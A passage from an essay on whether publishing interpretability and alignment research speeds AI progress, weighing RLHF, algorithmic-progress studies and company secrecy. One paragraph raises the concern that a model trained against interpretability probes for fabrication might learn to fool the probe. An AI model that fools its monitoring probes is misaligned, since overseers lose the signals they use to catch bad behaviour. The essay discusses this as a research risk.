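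These systems matter, at least to companies that want to process long texts cheaply, but it is less clear that Anthropic contributed much to them. Some of the layers come from research on linear attention, which began before Anthropic's paper, and engineers already had a strong commercial reason to look for alternatives to ordinary attention. If Anthropic had kept its findings private, similar models would probably have appeared a little later, perhaps by months.

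### Using interpretability to train models

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no case where making a network easier to interpret had also made it more capable. There is now at least one candidate, Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues present in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Users can trace its output to understandable concepts and to its training data, and it is competitive with open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is evidence against Casper's view that interpretability usually reduces performance.

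It doesn't show that interpretability made the model efficient, because models' efficiency varies a great deal for other reasons. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* Even after accounting for who made each model and when, they found that models near the top of the efficiency range used computing power 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

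The interpretability company Goodfire wants to use its tools during training. Its *Intentional design* describes a plan to find out what a model would learn from each piece of data and then change what it learns. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version in *Features as Rewards*. They used probes of a model's internal activity to detect when it was making things up, and rewarded it for avoiding this. Fabrications fell by 58 per cent, though this figure includes the effect of having the model make 32 attempts and keeping the best.

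As with RLHF, a model that makes up fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell. However, a model trained this way might learn to fool the probe. One person in the forum discussion *Goodfire and training on interpretability* worried that training on a tool eventually degrades the tool. Goodfire's researchers admitted on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* that their techniques were immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet. Publishing such a method could therefore harm safety without speeding up AI, if developers used it to train away the signals they rely on to catch bad behaviour.

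Engineers also study the insides of networks without help from safety researchers. Language models tend to give far too much attention to the first few words of a text, which is called an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding a kind of filter after each attention step improved performance and removed the sinks, and it explained why by comparing different versions of the filter. Qwen3.5's attention layers have such filters.

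### Ten per cent or a few days

In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, Habryka guessed that publishing norms like the ones they proposed could change the speed of AI progress by about 10 per cent. He wrote that this could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. He also said that if he wanted to build AGI as fast as possible, he would try to hire interpretability researchers such as Chris Olah of Anthropic.

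Habryka's opponent thought good engineers learned mostly from practical advice on topics like debugging. The two discussed betting on whether any of Olah's work would be among the ten things good engineers most recommended, which a survey could settle. The opponent accepted that norms might slow AI substantially, but thought they would also slow interpretability and do more harm than good.

A 10 per cent slowdown in AI progress would be a very large effect. If powerful AI were ten years away, it would arrive about 13 months later. If each result like RLHF brings powerful AI forward by four to eight weeks, based on Habryka's figures, safety researchers would have to prevent about 7 to 15 such results in a decade to cause that delay. Using Christiano's figure of a few days each, they would have to prevent about a hundred. People rarely name more than a handful of examples, and most of those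 are much less important than RLHF. Unless most of the large effects are hidden, 10 per cent looks too high for the effect of publishing norms alone.

Large estimates also face Christiano's objection in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that the supposed causes of faster progress explain "way more than 100%" of the variation in its pace. Two comments in the earlier argument about RLHF show why this doesn't refute any single estimate:

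- Suppose 100 independent events could each raise or lower AI investment by $10 billion. Their sizes add up to $1,000 billion, but they partly cancel out, so total investment typically varies by only about $100 billion.
- If a company needed both of its founders, each can truthfully say that it wouldn't exist without them. Their separate contributions then add up to two companies.

His objection still matters for a policy that covers many people. If either founder had stayed away, the company would never have started, so the other staying away too would have made no further difference. Likewise, a community can't work out how much its silence would delay AI by adding up the delay from each member's silence.

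### Do small ideas matter?

One can also estimate how much small ideas contribute to AI progress, whoever publishes them. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better training methods cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this reduction to particular ideas.

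Researchers changed one part of a small transformer at a time and measured how much computing power it then took to train. Most of the improvements increased training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a 21.7-fold increase in efficiency, but using all the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold increase because their effects overlapped.

They found much larger gains from two changes that help more as models grow. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. They extrapolated the gains to the computing power of 2023:

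| Change | Gain in efficiency by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times |
| The smaller improvements, combined | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally, the two large changes make up 88 per cent of the total, while a trick that cuts the cost of training by a tenth would contribute about 1.3 per cent. The earlier figure of a 100-fold saving from 44 such tricks is right only if their savings don't overlap. If they overlapped as much as the improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, training would be only about 22 times cheaper.

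This supports Millidge's view that a typical idea is not worth hiding. It also suggests that a few ideas matter enormously and may not look special at first. In the small experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one performance level and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A researcher who tested only one model size would have missed most of their importance, but testing several would have revealed the rising trend, which was a warning. Neither of the large changes came from safety research.

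There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures:

- Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments and extrapolated a long way. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that they stretched their results across five orders of magnitude, and that the pattern might change at larger scales.
- The 2024 study had looked for gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible.
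- *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the gains depended on scale but offers another explanation. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because large models were what they were building. If computing power had stopped growing, they might have looked for other methods.
- Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined old and new training methods with old and new collections of text. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made small models 12 times as efficient to train, while better methods made them only 3.7 times as efficient.

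Patel and Han also warned against dismissing small improvements in method. Many of these improvements keep very large training runs from failing, so developers can use more computing power, but this benefit hardly shows up in a small experiment. A safety researcher who publishes a way to stabilize training might therefore speed up AI more than she would expect from her own measurements.

Computing power seems to matter most for the strongest models. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 per cent of these models' performance to it. In their data, which end in March 2025, the computing power used to train the best models grew about 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

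RLHF probably sped up AI mainly by helping developers attract money for computing power. A safety result that makes AI easier to sell may therefore speed up AI more than a trick that makes training cheaper, even though only the trick looks like a capability idea. This supports Habryka's worry about alignment work that makes current systems more profitable. It also means that leaving technical details out of a paper may do little good, since investors respond to the product.

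### When companies stop publishing

OpenAI published its early work on RLHF and Anthropic its work on induction heads, but in 2026 an AI company might well keep a similarly useful result secret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may be able to stop their improvements in methods and data from spreading, which could slow everyone else considerably.

AI companies may also hold back alignment results. Tan guessed that they had some they could never publish. As a possible example, he pointed to Anthropic's recent description of how it shapes the motivations of its Claude models. It had so little detail that he wondered whether saying more would come too close to revealing the company's post-training secrets. He had no inside evidence, and a company may also write a short post because it is busy.

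If companies do hide more of their research, each idea published by an outsider becomes a larger share of what everyone else can read. Suppose the number of useful new ideas published each year falls from 100 to 20. For a developer that relies entirely on published work, each one then makes up 5 per cent of its new ideas instead of 1 per cent. For a leading company that finds another 200 ideas itself, the share rises only from about 0.3 to 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an outsider's decision not to publish may still matter to companies that are behind, even if it hardly affects the leaders. If AI systems produced ideas too, any one person's decision not to publish would matter less to both.

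The evidence on secret methods supports the same conclusion. Mertens and colleagues found that differences between companies' methods mattered most for smaller models, where some developers used computing power up to 61 times as efficiently as others. So publishing the training trick involving the idle components would probably help smaller developers catch up more than it would help the leaders move ahead. It would also help academics and independent safety researchers, who mostly work with small models.

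Independent researchers also lose more when one of them withholds a safety finding, because they can't see what the companies have learned. In a November 2025 note, Tan described the companies as racing towards AGI with a limited safety budget, which they spend according to how important and manageable each problem seems. He thought outsiders could influence this spending by showing that a problem matters or is easier to solve than people assumed, and by developing methods that companies can readily adopt. All of this requires outsiders to share their findings with the companies.
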